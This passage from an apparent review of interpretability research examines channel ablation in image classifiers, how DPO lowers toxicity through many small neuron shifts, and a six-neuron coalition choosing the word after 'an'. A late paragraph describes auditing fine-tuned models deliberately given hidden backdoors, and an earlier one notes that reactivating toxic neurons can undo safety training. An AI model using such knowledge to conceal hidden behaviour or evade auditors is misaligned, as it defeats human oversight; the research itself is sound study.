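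In the ablation test, the group removed the channels with the largest weights in the mode that best matched a class. In the preservation test, they kept only those channels. They scored both tests by dividing the accuracy on the class after the change by the accuracy before it.

In one example, they used the class "black widow", a spider, and removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that correlated best with the class. This is at most about 41 channels, since ResNet-50's widest layers have 2,048. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network still classified black widows accurately but failed on other classes.

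The group then extended the tests to all 1,000 classes, varying the share of channels and comparing each target class with a randomly chosen other class. Eliminating the target class took fewer removals with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations, and the contribution modes also did better in the preservation test. The summary score is the area between the curves for the target class and the other class, divided by the area for the other class. This score rose sharply between blocks 6 and 7, which the authors think may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning.

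Another test treated all dog breeds as one category. Removing the channels of the dog-related modes in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs but left other classes largely unaffected.

These results are good evidence that contributions are a better guide than activations to which channels a class depends on. Several features of the tests limit what else follows:

- The preservation test measures accuracy only on images of the class in question. A damaged network that answered "black widow" to every photograph would score 100% on black widows and zero on everything else, which would look like success. Bau and colleagues' test gives such a network 50%.
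- A randomly chosen comparison class is rarely a close relative. ImageNet has five other spider classes, and damage to those would hardly show up in the average.
- The modes came from the same validation images that the group used to test them. This could inflate the results, although it applies equally to the modes built from activations.
- The comparison is with patterns of activation. The paper does not compare its modes with a ranking of single channels by contribution or by single ablation, so it does not establish that looking for patterns was necessary. Bau and colleagues' results suggest that a single-channel ranking might have done well.

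The group also tested a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They ran six trials per layer, each with ten target classes, and removed between 1% and 99% of the units. Ranking by contribution again identified better units to target than ranking by activation did, but the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50.

In the residual stream, modes built from activations correlated more strongly with classes than modes built from contributions. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the units in the activation modes hurt other classes more than the target class. The paper attributes this to some of these units carrying information about a class while lowering its score. A strong correlation with a class was therefore a poor guide to which units were needed to recognise it.

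### Contributing together and replacing one another

A mode is a set of channels that contribute on the same images. Channels can contribute together without being able to replace one another, so the channels in a mode are not necessarily redundant. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 1 on pictures of black widows and 0 on all other pictures, and consider three ways the output could depend on them.

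| Output y | Contribution of each channel | Drop when both are removed | Drop when one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The exact contributions are identical in all three networks, so the autoencoder would find the same mode in each. Removing both channels has the same effect in each network, and so does keeping both. Only removing a single channel shows whether the two are substitutes, independent contributors or mutually dependent. CODEC's tests remove or keep whole groups of top-weighted channels, so they cannot distinguish between these relations within a mode.

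The opposite error is also possible, because channels that can substitute for each other can end up in different modes. Suppose the output is the larger of h₁ and h₂, and on one image h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.9. Along a straight path from zero, integrated gradients assign the whole contribution to h₁ and none to h₂, although removing h₁ would lower the output only from 1 to 0.9. On another image the values are swapped, and h₂ gets the whole contribution. Integrated gradients never credit both channels on the same image, even though either channel could replace the other with little change in the output.

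A researcher could test whether the channels in a mode are substitutes by comparing their individual and joint effects on the class score. Using the score avoids the problem that counting correct answers caused with the digit classifier.

The distinction also matters for CODEC's results on the retina. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) built a network that models the retina's response to natural scenes and can be interpreted in terms of real interneurons, the cells that connect other nerve cells. Melander's group analysed a three-layer version with eight channels in each of the first two layers. It predicts the firing of 4 to 17 ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. The group used surprisal, −log₂ P(x), as the output, which is large when the cells' joint response x is unusual.

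Different modes drove the model's ganglion cells at different times. The visual pattern a cell was most sensitive to also changed with the combination of active modes, from a centre with a contrasting surround to oriented or textured shapes. This analysis uses correlations and gradients, not removal tests. It suggests which interneurons may act together, and the authors present the modes as hypotheses to test in real cells.

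Evidence that many units hold similar information is also inconclusive. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a new linear readout on a random 20% of the units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, the readout's accuracy was within 5% of that of a readout trained on the whole layer. The share of units they could discard depended on the task. While keeping 90% of the full accuracy, they could drop 90% of the units on CIFAR10 but only 20% on a set of images of 102 kinds of flower.

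This is compatible with Melander's finding that removing 2% of channels can ruin accuracy on a class in the same type of network. A new readout can learn to use whatever information remains, whereas an ablated network keeps its old weights. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, and then retrained the network. A single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even after they had removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer. The remaining filters could learn to compensate for the missing ones, but they did not do so before retraining.

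## Toxicity training: many small shifts instead of a few toxic neurons

Developers often retrain language models to change their behaviour, for instance to make them produce fewer insults and slurs. Comparing each hidden unit before and after training can help find where the change came from. Researchers first attributed the reduction in toxic language to a small set of neurons, but a later test showed that those neurons accounted for only a minor part of it.

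### The toxic-neuron explanation

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the preferred continuation and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. The formula doesn't refer to any neurons, so training can spread the change over them in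 any way that lowers the loss.

Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 MLP neurons, using 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. To find the neurons involved in toxicity, they first trained a linear probe, which is a direction in the residual stream. The further the stream points along this direction, the more likely the text is to be toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out online comments correctly.

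Lee and colleagues selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors (their outgoing weights) were most closely aligned with the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one such neuron's output vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the weights, and the toxic output vectors remained, but the toxic neurons activated less. Lee and colleagues concluded that tiny weight changes across the layers add up to an offset that keeps the residual stream away from the regions that trigger these neurons. They could also undo the training by reactivating the toxic neurons, which would help to explain why users can so easily get trained models to misbehave.

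These experiments are good evidence that the toxic neurons can make the output more or less toxic. They don't measure how much of DPO's effect depends on damping those neurons, because other neurons may have changed too.

### Patching 256 neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured that share in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). They trained four models with DPO: GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They then patched chosen neurons in each original model, setting their activations to the average values those neurons had after DPO. If DPO works by damping toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect.

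The test used 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. A classifier called Detoxify scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how likely it was to be toxic. These scores are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different classifier.

Yang and colleagues patched the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, twice as many as in the earlier study. In Llama, patching lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. Patching therefore produced about 3% of DPO's reduction. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2.

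They also tried a narrower definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if its output vector promoted at least one recognisably toxic word. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in the other models. Patching them reproduced about 20% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other models.

The effect is small partly because a neuron's alignment with the probe depends only on its outgoing weights, which Mozer and Smolensky already distrusted as a guide to importance. Most of the 100 most toxic-aligned neurons in GPT-2 had weakly negative activations both before and after DPO. A neuron with a negative activation adds a negative multiple of its output vector, so those neurons were already pushing slightly away from toxic words before training.

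The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues found do have an unusually large influence on toxicity. The 256 neurons are only 0.26% of all MLP neurons in GPT-2 and 0.06% in Mistral. Patching them produced 24% and 16.5% of DPO's effect, respectively, though most of the effect came from elsewhere.

### Shifts that nearly cancel

To look for the rest, Yang and colleagues gave every MLP neuron a score for how far DPO had moved its contribution away from toxicity:

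Δᵢ = (aᵢvᵢ − aᵢ′vᵢ′) · p / |p|

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's activation and output vector before DPO, aᵢ′ and vᵢ′ are the same quantities afterwards, and p is the probe. The dot product with p / |p| keeps only the part of the change that lies along the toxicity direction. Since DPO leaves the output vectors almost unchanged, the formula is close to

Δᵢ ≈ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × (vᵢ · p / |p|)

This is contribution analysis with toxicity as the output. A positive score means that the neuron now adds less toxicity, or removes more.

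Most neurons had shifted a little. The average shift in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral. In GPT-2, 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, but 42% moved towards it. In the other three models, only 52% or 53% moved away.

Within each layer, the movements towards and away from toxicity were large but mostly cancelled, leaving a small net movement away from it. The 45-unit linear example was simpler because all its contributions had the same sign. Suppose instead that 52 neurons each move one step away from toxicity and 48 each move one step towards it. The net movement is four steps away, so any five of the 52 neurons "account for" 125% of it. When contributions cancel like this, a neuron's percentage of the net change is a poor measure of how much the result depends on it.

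Like other contributions, Δᵢ measures only a neuron's direct influence, and in this case only along a single direction. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity tended to grow with depth, but caution that this may be partly because they used a probe trained on the last layer.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues then sorted the neurons that had moved away from toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's output vector pointed towards toxicity or away from it ("anti-toxic") and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. The invented numbers below show how a neuron in each group can help reduce toxicity.

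| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Component along probe | Activation before → after | Toxicity added before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | +0.5 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.100 → 0.075 |
| Toxic | Negative | +0.5 | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.050 → −0.075 |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | −0.5 | 0.20 → 0.25 | −0.100 → −0.125 |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.050 → 0.025 |

All four neurons have the same score, Δᵢ = 0.025. Lower activations in toxic-aligned neurons and higher activations in anti-toxic neurons both help reduce toxicity. The toxic-neuron explanation accounts for only the first row.

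In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons that moved away from toxicity. In GPT-2, 90% of these neurons have negative activations. Yang and colleagues attribute the negative activations to modern activation functions, which let through small negative values where ReLU would give zero.

Negative activations have another source in Llama, Gemma and Mistral, where a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be positive or negative. A neuron in these models can therefore have a strongly negative activation while its gate is open. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts and whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. A search limited to positive activations would miss what this neuron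 does.

Yang and colleagues patched the four groups cumulatively, adding one group at a time. The table gives the average toxicity scores.

| Neurons patched in the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic-aligned | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Toxic with positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
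| + anti-toxic with negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| + toxic with negative activation | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| + anti-toxic with positive activation (all four) | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| *For comparison: full DPO* | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral (121% and 117% of DPO's effect) and less in Llama and Gemma (85% and 94%). The paper's appendix gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but patching reduced toxicity more than DPO by either figure.

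In Llama, the first group lowered the score by 0.008, and the next three lowered it by 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The last group had 14 times the effect of the first, even though the groups are about equal in size and contributed roughly equally to the change in projection.

The last group may matter more, or its effect may depend on the other three already being patched. A model picks the most probable next word, so a modest push away from a swear word doesn't change the output until another word becomes more probable. Patching the groups in one fixed order cannot separate these explanations, just as removing the three substitutes one after another gave the credit to whichever came last. Four groups have only 16 combinations, and Yang and colleagues report five of them. With results for the other eleven, one could calculate each group's exact Shapley value.

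This also affects the result for the 256 toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues patched them in an otherwise unchanged model, where the first group in Llama also had very little effect. The toxic neurons might have a larger effect if the other neurons had already shifted. The range of 2.5% to 24% is therefore their effect when patched alone, and their share of DPO's joint effect could be higher.

In Mistral, patching the first group of about 71,000 neurons, which all moved away from toxicity, lowered the score by only 0.005. Patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons lowered it by 0.052. The change in projection is evidently a poor predictor of how much a set of neurons will change the text.

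### Selection by outcome

Every neuron has an output vector that points towards or away from toxicity and an activation that is positive or negative. The four groups therefore include every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and leave out every neuron that moved in the harmful one. Copying only the helpful changes should make the model less toxic, and Yang and colleagues give this as the likely reason their patch can outperform DPO.

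The selection could produce a similar result even if the shifts had nothing to do with toxicity. If training shifted each activation slightly at random, about half of the shifts would point away from toxicity, and copying only those would lower the toxicity score. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random, having found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between the shift in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe. A useful control would shuffle the shifts among neurons, select the ones that now point away from toxicity and patch those. If the score fell just as far, we would learn about the probe and the selection rule from the success of the four groups, but little about DPO.

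In another experiment, which comes close to this control, Yang and colleagues edited the original models without using anything from the DPO-trained versions. They took the 55% of toxic-aligned neurons and the 55% of anti-toxic neurons that ranked highest by alignment with the probe, then lowered the activations of the first group by 1% of their size and raised those of the second by 1%. Toxicity scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in every model.

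This is strong evidence that many tiny shifts in the right direction can make a model much less toxic, but weaker evidence that DPO works this way, because the edits succeed whether or not DPO makes similar changes. The edits also made Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences less similar to the real text. The overlap score was 0.225 originally, 0.221 after DPO and 0.196 after the edits.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite patch, copying only the changes in neurons that had moved towards toxicity, and the scores rose in all four models. The helpful and harmful groups together include every MLP neuron, so we can check whether their separate effects add up to the effect of DPO.

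| Change in toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the helpful half | −0.406 | −0.218 | −0.228 | −0.369 |
| Patching the harmful half | +0.308 | +0.040 | +0.198 | +0.104 |
| Sum of the two | −0.098 | −0.178 | −0.030 | −0.265 |
| Full DPO | −0.335 | −0.255 | −0.243 | −0.316 |

The separate effects of the two halves add up to less than DPO's effect in every model, and to only an eighth of it in Gemma. The two halves may form a coalition, but the gap could also arise because DPO changes attention heads, which the patches leave alone, or because the toxicity score has a floor and a ceiling. Patching both halves at once would help to distinguish these explanations. A score close to DPO's would mean that the MLP neurons were enough to produce its effect and that the halves' effects were not additive.

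The patched value is an average over all prompts and 20 generated word-pieces per prompt. If patching was done as described, it holds each neuron at a constant and removes its variation from word to word, as mean ablation does. Part of the measured effect could come from this freezing instead of the shift. Freezing cannot explain all of the effect, because patching one half of the neurons lowered toxicity and patching the other half raised it. Patching each neuron with its own average from before DPO would measure how much freezing contributes.

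The labels "toxic" and "anti-toxic" also depend on using a single direction for toxicity. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead, corresponding roughly to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the neurons' output vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. The neurons could then no longer be sorted into the four groups, since the same neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another.

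The finding about the 256 neurons is better supported than the one about the four groups. Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons by their output vectors, without looking at how DPO had changed them, so the choice did not favour either answer.

### Why the published shares differ

Earlier versions of this work gave different figures for the toxic neurons' share. A workshop paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put it at 31.8%, and a later version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), put it at 4.9%. Both figures come from projecting activations onto a toxicity probe, which measures a change in the residual stream. The published range of 2.5% to 24% measures a change in behaviour, because it comes from patching neurons and scoring the text the model then writes.

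The two projection figures can differ widely because a projection share depends on which neurons count as toxic and on what total is used. Suppose the neurons that reduce toxicity move a total of 100 units away from it, including 5 units from the toxic neurons, while the rest move 84 units towards it. The toxic neurons then account for 5% of the movement away from toxicity but 31% of the net movement, which is 16 units. These numbers are invented and may not explain the drop from 31.8% to 4.9%, but they show why a projection share means little unless the total is stated. Patching avoids this problem by comparing two toxicity scores, although its result depends on which other neurons the researcher has already patched.

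### Few or many changed neurons elsewhere

Other comparisons of models before and after training have found smaller sets of neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looked for neurons responsible for safe behaviour more broadly, such as refusing harmful requests. It reports that patching about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety performance on several sets of provocative prompts, without affecting general ability. In a model as large as Llama-3.1-8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons, far more than 256 but far fewer than half.

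The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues counted the neurons that moved in a helpful direction rather than finding the smallest set that reproduces the effect. They ranked neurons by Δᵢ but patched whole groups, so a much smaller set of high-ranking neurons might have been enough. The safety study also found that the neurons important for safety overlap heavily with those important for helpfulness, but that safety and helpfulness require different activations of the same neurons, which is a reason to be careful about calling any of them "safety neurons".

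In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. Other researchers had deliberately trained the fine-tuned models to have hidden flaws, such as a backdoor that a particular input triggers. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each flaw and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in the original training. The neurons they identified helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour.

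This finding is about the kind of change fine-tuning makes, and it could hold whether few or many neurons change. An auditor needs only some neurons that reveal the behaviour, even if thousands of others contribute to it. The reuse of old functions does fit both toxicity studies, which found that DPO left the output vectors almost intact and changed how strongly the neurons activated.

Models with one deliberately trained flaw may also be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow topic leaves strong biases in a model's activations, from which simple tools can recover the topic. They suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the biases. They warn that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models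 trained more broadly, such as chat assistants. The same caution applies to toxicity training on a single kind of contrast.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ran. Its average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. Thousands of small contributions from weak activations could still determine whether a toxic prompt gets a toxic answer, because an average over all kinds of text can hide a large effect on a few. Similarly, removing the bed-detecting channel barely changed an image classifier's overall accuracy but hurt its accuracy on youth hostels. Researchers could test this by switching off the weak activations in a model before and after DPO. If the difference in toxicity between the two versions remained, it would not depend on the weakly active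 neurons.

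## Six neurons that choose the word after "an"

Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the six "an" neurons by searching Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly appear together, and only then asking what each group does. The toxicity researchers, by contrast, started with a behaviour and looked for the neurons behind it.

### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

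Half of the ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia, and a quarter from mathematical text. On each prompt, Shilov's group scored the MLP neurons at the last position by the size of gradient times activation. They listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 of the model's 32 layers.

The quota of five per layer helps find coalitions. Units that can replace one another often have small gradients, as the three substitutes in the toy network did, and a fixed threshold would discard them. The quota keeps a neuron with a small score if that score is among the five highest in its layer. It doesn't help with perfect substitutes, whose scores are exactly zero.

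Next, the group linked neurons that appeared on the same lists unusually often. They compared each shared count with the count expected by chance, because a neuron that appears on many lists will share some of them with almost any other neuron. Suppose two neurons each make the list on one prompt in a thousand. By chance, they would share about 10 of the ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3. The group required a shared count at least eight standard deviations above chance, which in this example means about 36 prompts.

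The Leiden algorithm then divided the web of links into communities, groups of neurons linked more strongly to each other than to neurons outside the group. The researchers ran it at six settings of resolution, which controls community size, then pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons that appeared on the lists for more than 20% of prompts, and left these running in every test.

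Neurons in a community matter on the same prompts, like the channels in a CODEC mode, but this doesn't show that the community matters as a whole. Shilov's group therefore tested the communities on another ten million prompts, using thresholds of 0.7 for necessity and 0.2 for sufficiency. A community could pass the tests in all its layers or only in some.

### Removing the six and keeping the six

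The six "an" neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, one in each. Their community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To find out whether the six neurons also matter on "an" prompts in general, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 such prompts at random, whether or not the community had passed the tests on them.

| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in probability of the top word |
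|---|---|---|
| The six "an" neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All MLP neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

A KL divergence of 4.99 means that the words the model originally favoured become about 150 times less probable, on a geometric average. At 0.053, they lose about 5% of their probability. Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

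For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top word is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes the top word to "crucial", with a probability of 0.33. "Crucial" fits the meaning but not the article, so the six neurons evidently supply the preference for a word that starts with a vowel, while other parts of the model supply the meaning. Removing the neurons has almost no effect on some prompts. For example, the model can still predict "example" after "to give you an", presumably because it has learned the whole phrase.

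The six neurons and the four always-on ones are 10 of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. They are sufficient only in a limited sense, because the attention heads and the MLP neurons in the other 26 layers were running normally.

Removing only the six neurons did more damage (4.99) than removing them along with nearly all the other MLP neurons in their layers (3.15), so the other neurons don't seem to back up the six on a typical prompt. If anything, they push the prediction further from the original once the six are removed.

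All these removals set activations to zero, which can exaggerate the role of a neuron whose activation hardly varies. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroing twelve neurons in a small model cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. This doubt applies less to the "an" neurons, because a constant signal would probably matter on many kinds of prompt, and their community passed almost only on prompts ending in "an". Replacing their activations with values from prompts that end in "a" would test this directly.

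### All 64 subsets

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. They removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the four always-on ones, and tried all 2⁶ = 64 ways of keeping or removing the six.

| "An" neurons still present | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
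| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Even allowing for rounding, the six single effects add up to at most 0.12, while the joint effect is 4.50. Testing pairs would have revealed an interaction of about 0.6 between the neurons in layers 5 and 14, but that is only about an eighth of the joint effect. The effect of removing those two neurons would also fall just short of the study's own threshold of 0.7.

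The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. Adding it to a network with none of the others lowers the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, 86% of the way to the value for all six. Removing it from the full group raises the divergence by 0.01 or less. A researcher who added neurons one at a time would call it the main cause of the behaviour, while one who removed them one at a time would call it irrelevant. The six neurons follow the same pattern as the three substitutes, except that some have larger effects than others.

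The results also rule out a simple relay, in which each neuron needs the one before it. The neuron in layer 14 still produces most of the effect when the five earlier ones are removed, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 remain effective without the layer 14 neuron.

### Votes that may simply add up

Shilov and colleagues call the arrangement "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same behaviour and can partly substitute for one another. The comparison with voting is apt, but voting can produce the results in this table even if no neuron ever compensates for another.

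Let q be the total probability that the model gives to words beginning with a vowel, and let m be the log-odds of such a word:

m = ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose the intact model gives these words nearly all the probability, and removing neurons lowers q without changing which vowel words the model prefers. The KL divergence is then approximately

−ln q = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This curve is almost flat when m is large and positive, and falls almost in a straight line when m is negative. A neuron that always adds the same amount to m therefore seems to have no effect while the other neurons keep m high, but a large effect once they are removed.

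The measured values fit this account quite well. Suppose m is −4.5 with all six neurons removed, the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 add 4.6, 3.9 and 2.2, and the other three add 2.5 in total. The formula then gives 0.64 with only the layer-14 neuron in place, 0.60 with the neurons in layers 5 and 14 missing, 2.13 with the layer-12 neuron missing as well, and 4.51 with all six missing. Each is about 0.05 below the measured value, which is close to the 0.06 distortion that remains with all six in place. One comparison fits less well, because these votes would make layers 12 and 14 a better pair than layers 5 and 12, but in the experiment they did no better.

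The fit is weak evidence, because it uses five adjustable numbers to match only a few more measurements. But it shows that the large gap between single and joint effects could come from the shape of the KL divergence, just as the paired effects in the digit classifier could come from counting correct answers. Recording m in each of the 64 runs would help test this. If each neuron shifts m by the same amount regardless of which others are present, the six neurons' effects on the log-odds are additive, and the neurons form a coalition only when effects are measured by KL divergence.

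It would also help to know whether all six neurons push the residual stream in the same direction. Shilov's group suspect that some communities repeat one or two directions across layers, while others carry out successive steps of a computation. If the six share a direction, removing that direction once, as *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends, should do about as much damage as removing all six neurons.

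### What the subset test leaves open

The subset test used a network that had already lost almost all the other MLP neurons in the six layers. It measures how the six neurons can substitute for one another there, and removing a single "an" neuron from the intact model could have a different effect. Other neurons might compensate and make the effect smaller, or they might make it larger, as the comparison between 4.99 and 3.15 suggests. Single-neuron tests are ordinarily run on the intact model, so the 0.06 to 0.07 is only indirect evidence of what such tests would show.

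A prompt could enter the sample only if keeping the six neurons preserved the prediction and removing the layers' MLP neurons disrupted it. This selection partly explains why the value is low with all six present and high with none. The evidence of redundancy comes from the subsets in between, for which the selection didn't require any particular result.

Another community, which behaves quite differently, has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that help the model copy names from earlier in a text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model continues "should check the" with "Delta", and the model without the seven neurons continues with "location". When Shilov and colleagues ran the same kind of subset test, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so a single-neuron test under these conditions would have found that neuron. The missing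 MLP neurons are a more serious concern here, because the test had already removed anything in those layers that might have compensated for its loss.

### How common small groups are

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution, meaning that a community passed all the tests within that layer. A single community explained at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and at least twelve on 3.3%. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, they still explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

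As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons among the communities within each layer, so each community kept its size and layers but lost its original members. They did this in a smaller run, in which they used one million prompts to find the communities and also compared several ways of scoring neurons.

| How the communities were built | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 9.94% |
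| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation size alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The real communities explain more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so most of their coverage is not due to luck. But the shuffled communities still explain 3% of prompts. A shuffled community might pass the tests because it happens to contain one powerful neuron, like the copying neuron in layer 23, while its other neurons contribute little. Passing therefore shows that a group is necessary and sufficient in its layers, but not that its members depend on one another or can replace one another.

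The table also shows that scoring single neurons by activation size before grouping them produced communities that did no better than shuffled ones. This agrees with the weak results for activation size in image classifiers.

Shilov's group had a language model sort 5,281 of the communities into broad classes by the behaviour they support, and caution that its labels may be inaccurate. Common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 42.3% of the communities. Grammar accounted for only 2.9%, but its communities explained 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained, because rules like the one for "an" apply so often. Retrieval and computation together accounted for 2.9% of those prompts. Small groups of neurons can affect factual answers. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, its answer to a Lion King riddle changed from "Scar" to "Simba". But Shone and Dunlap found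 that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

The true figure could be higher than 10.3%. The search covered only the last position of each prompt, so it would miss a computation that begins several words earlier. It can also miss groups whose members score too low to make the lists. At any one resolution, it assigns each neuron to a single community, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

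The size of a group also depends on the test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the same model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They needed about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. For a similar task, choosing "is" or "are" after "there", Shilov's group found a community of nine neurons. But they were explaining one construction within nine layers, and they left the rest of the model intact. Arora and colleagues took neurons from anywhere in the model, counted a neuron separately at each word position and replaced all other activations with their averages.

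### Neuron counts in larger models

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, asked how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. Their work accompanies Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first translating them into other units. The Qwen model they tested is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each word-piece to a few of many small MLP blocks. Loss rose 2.9% when they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts.

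This experiment removes all the weak activations at once, so it would have exposed a large coalition among them if the coalition mattered for ordinary text. Commenting on the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of test texts is crucial and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

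A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether the result holds for models of other sizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. In four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per word-piece |
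|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

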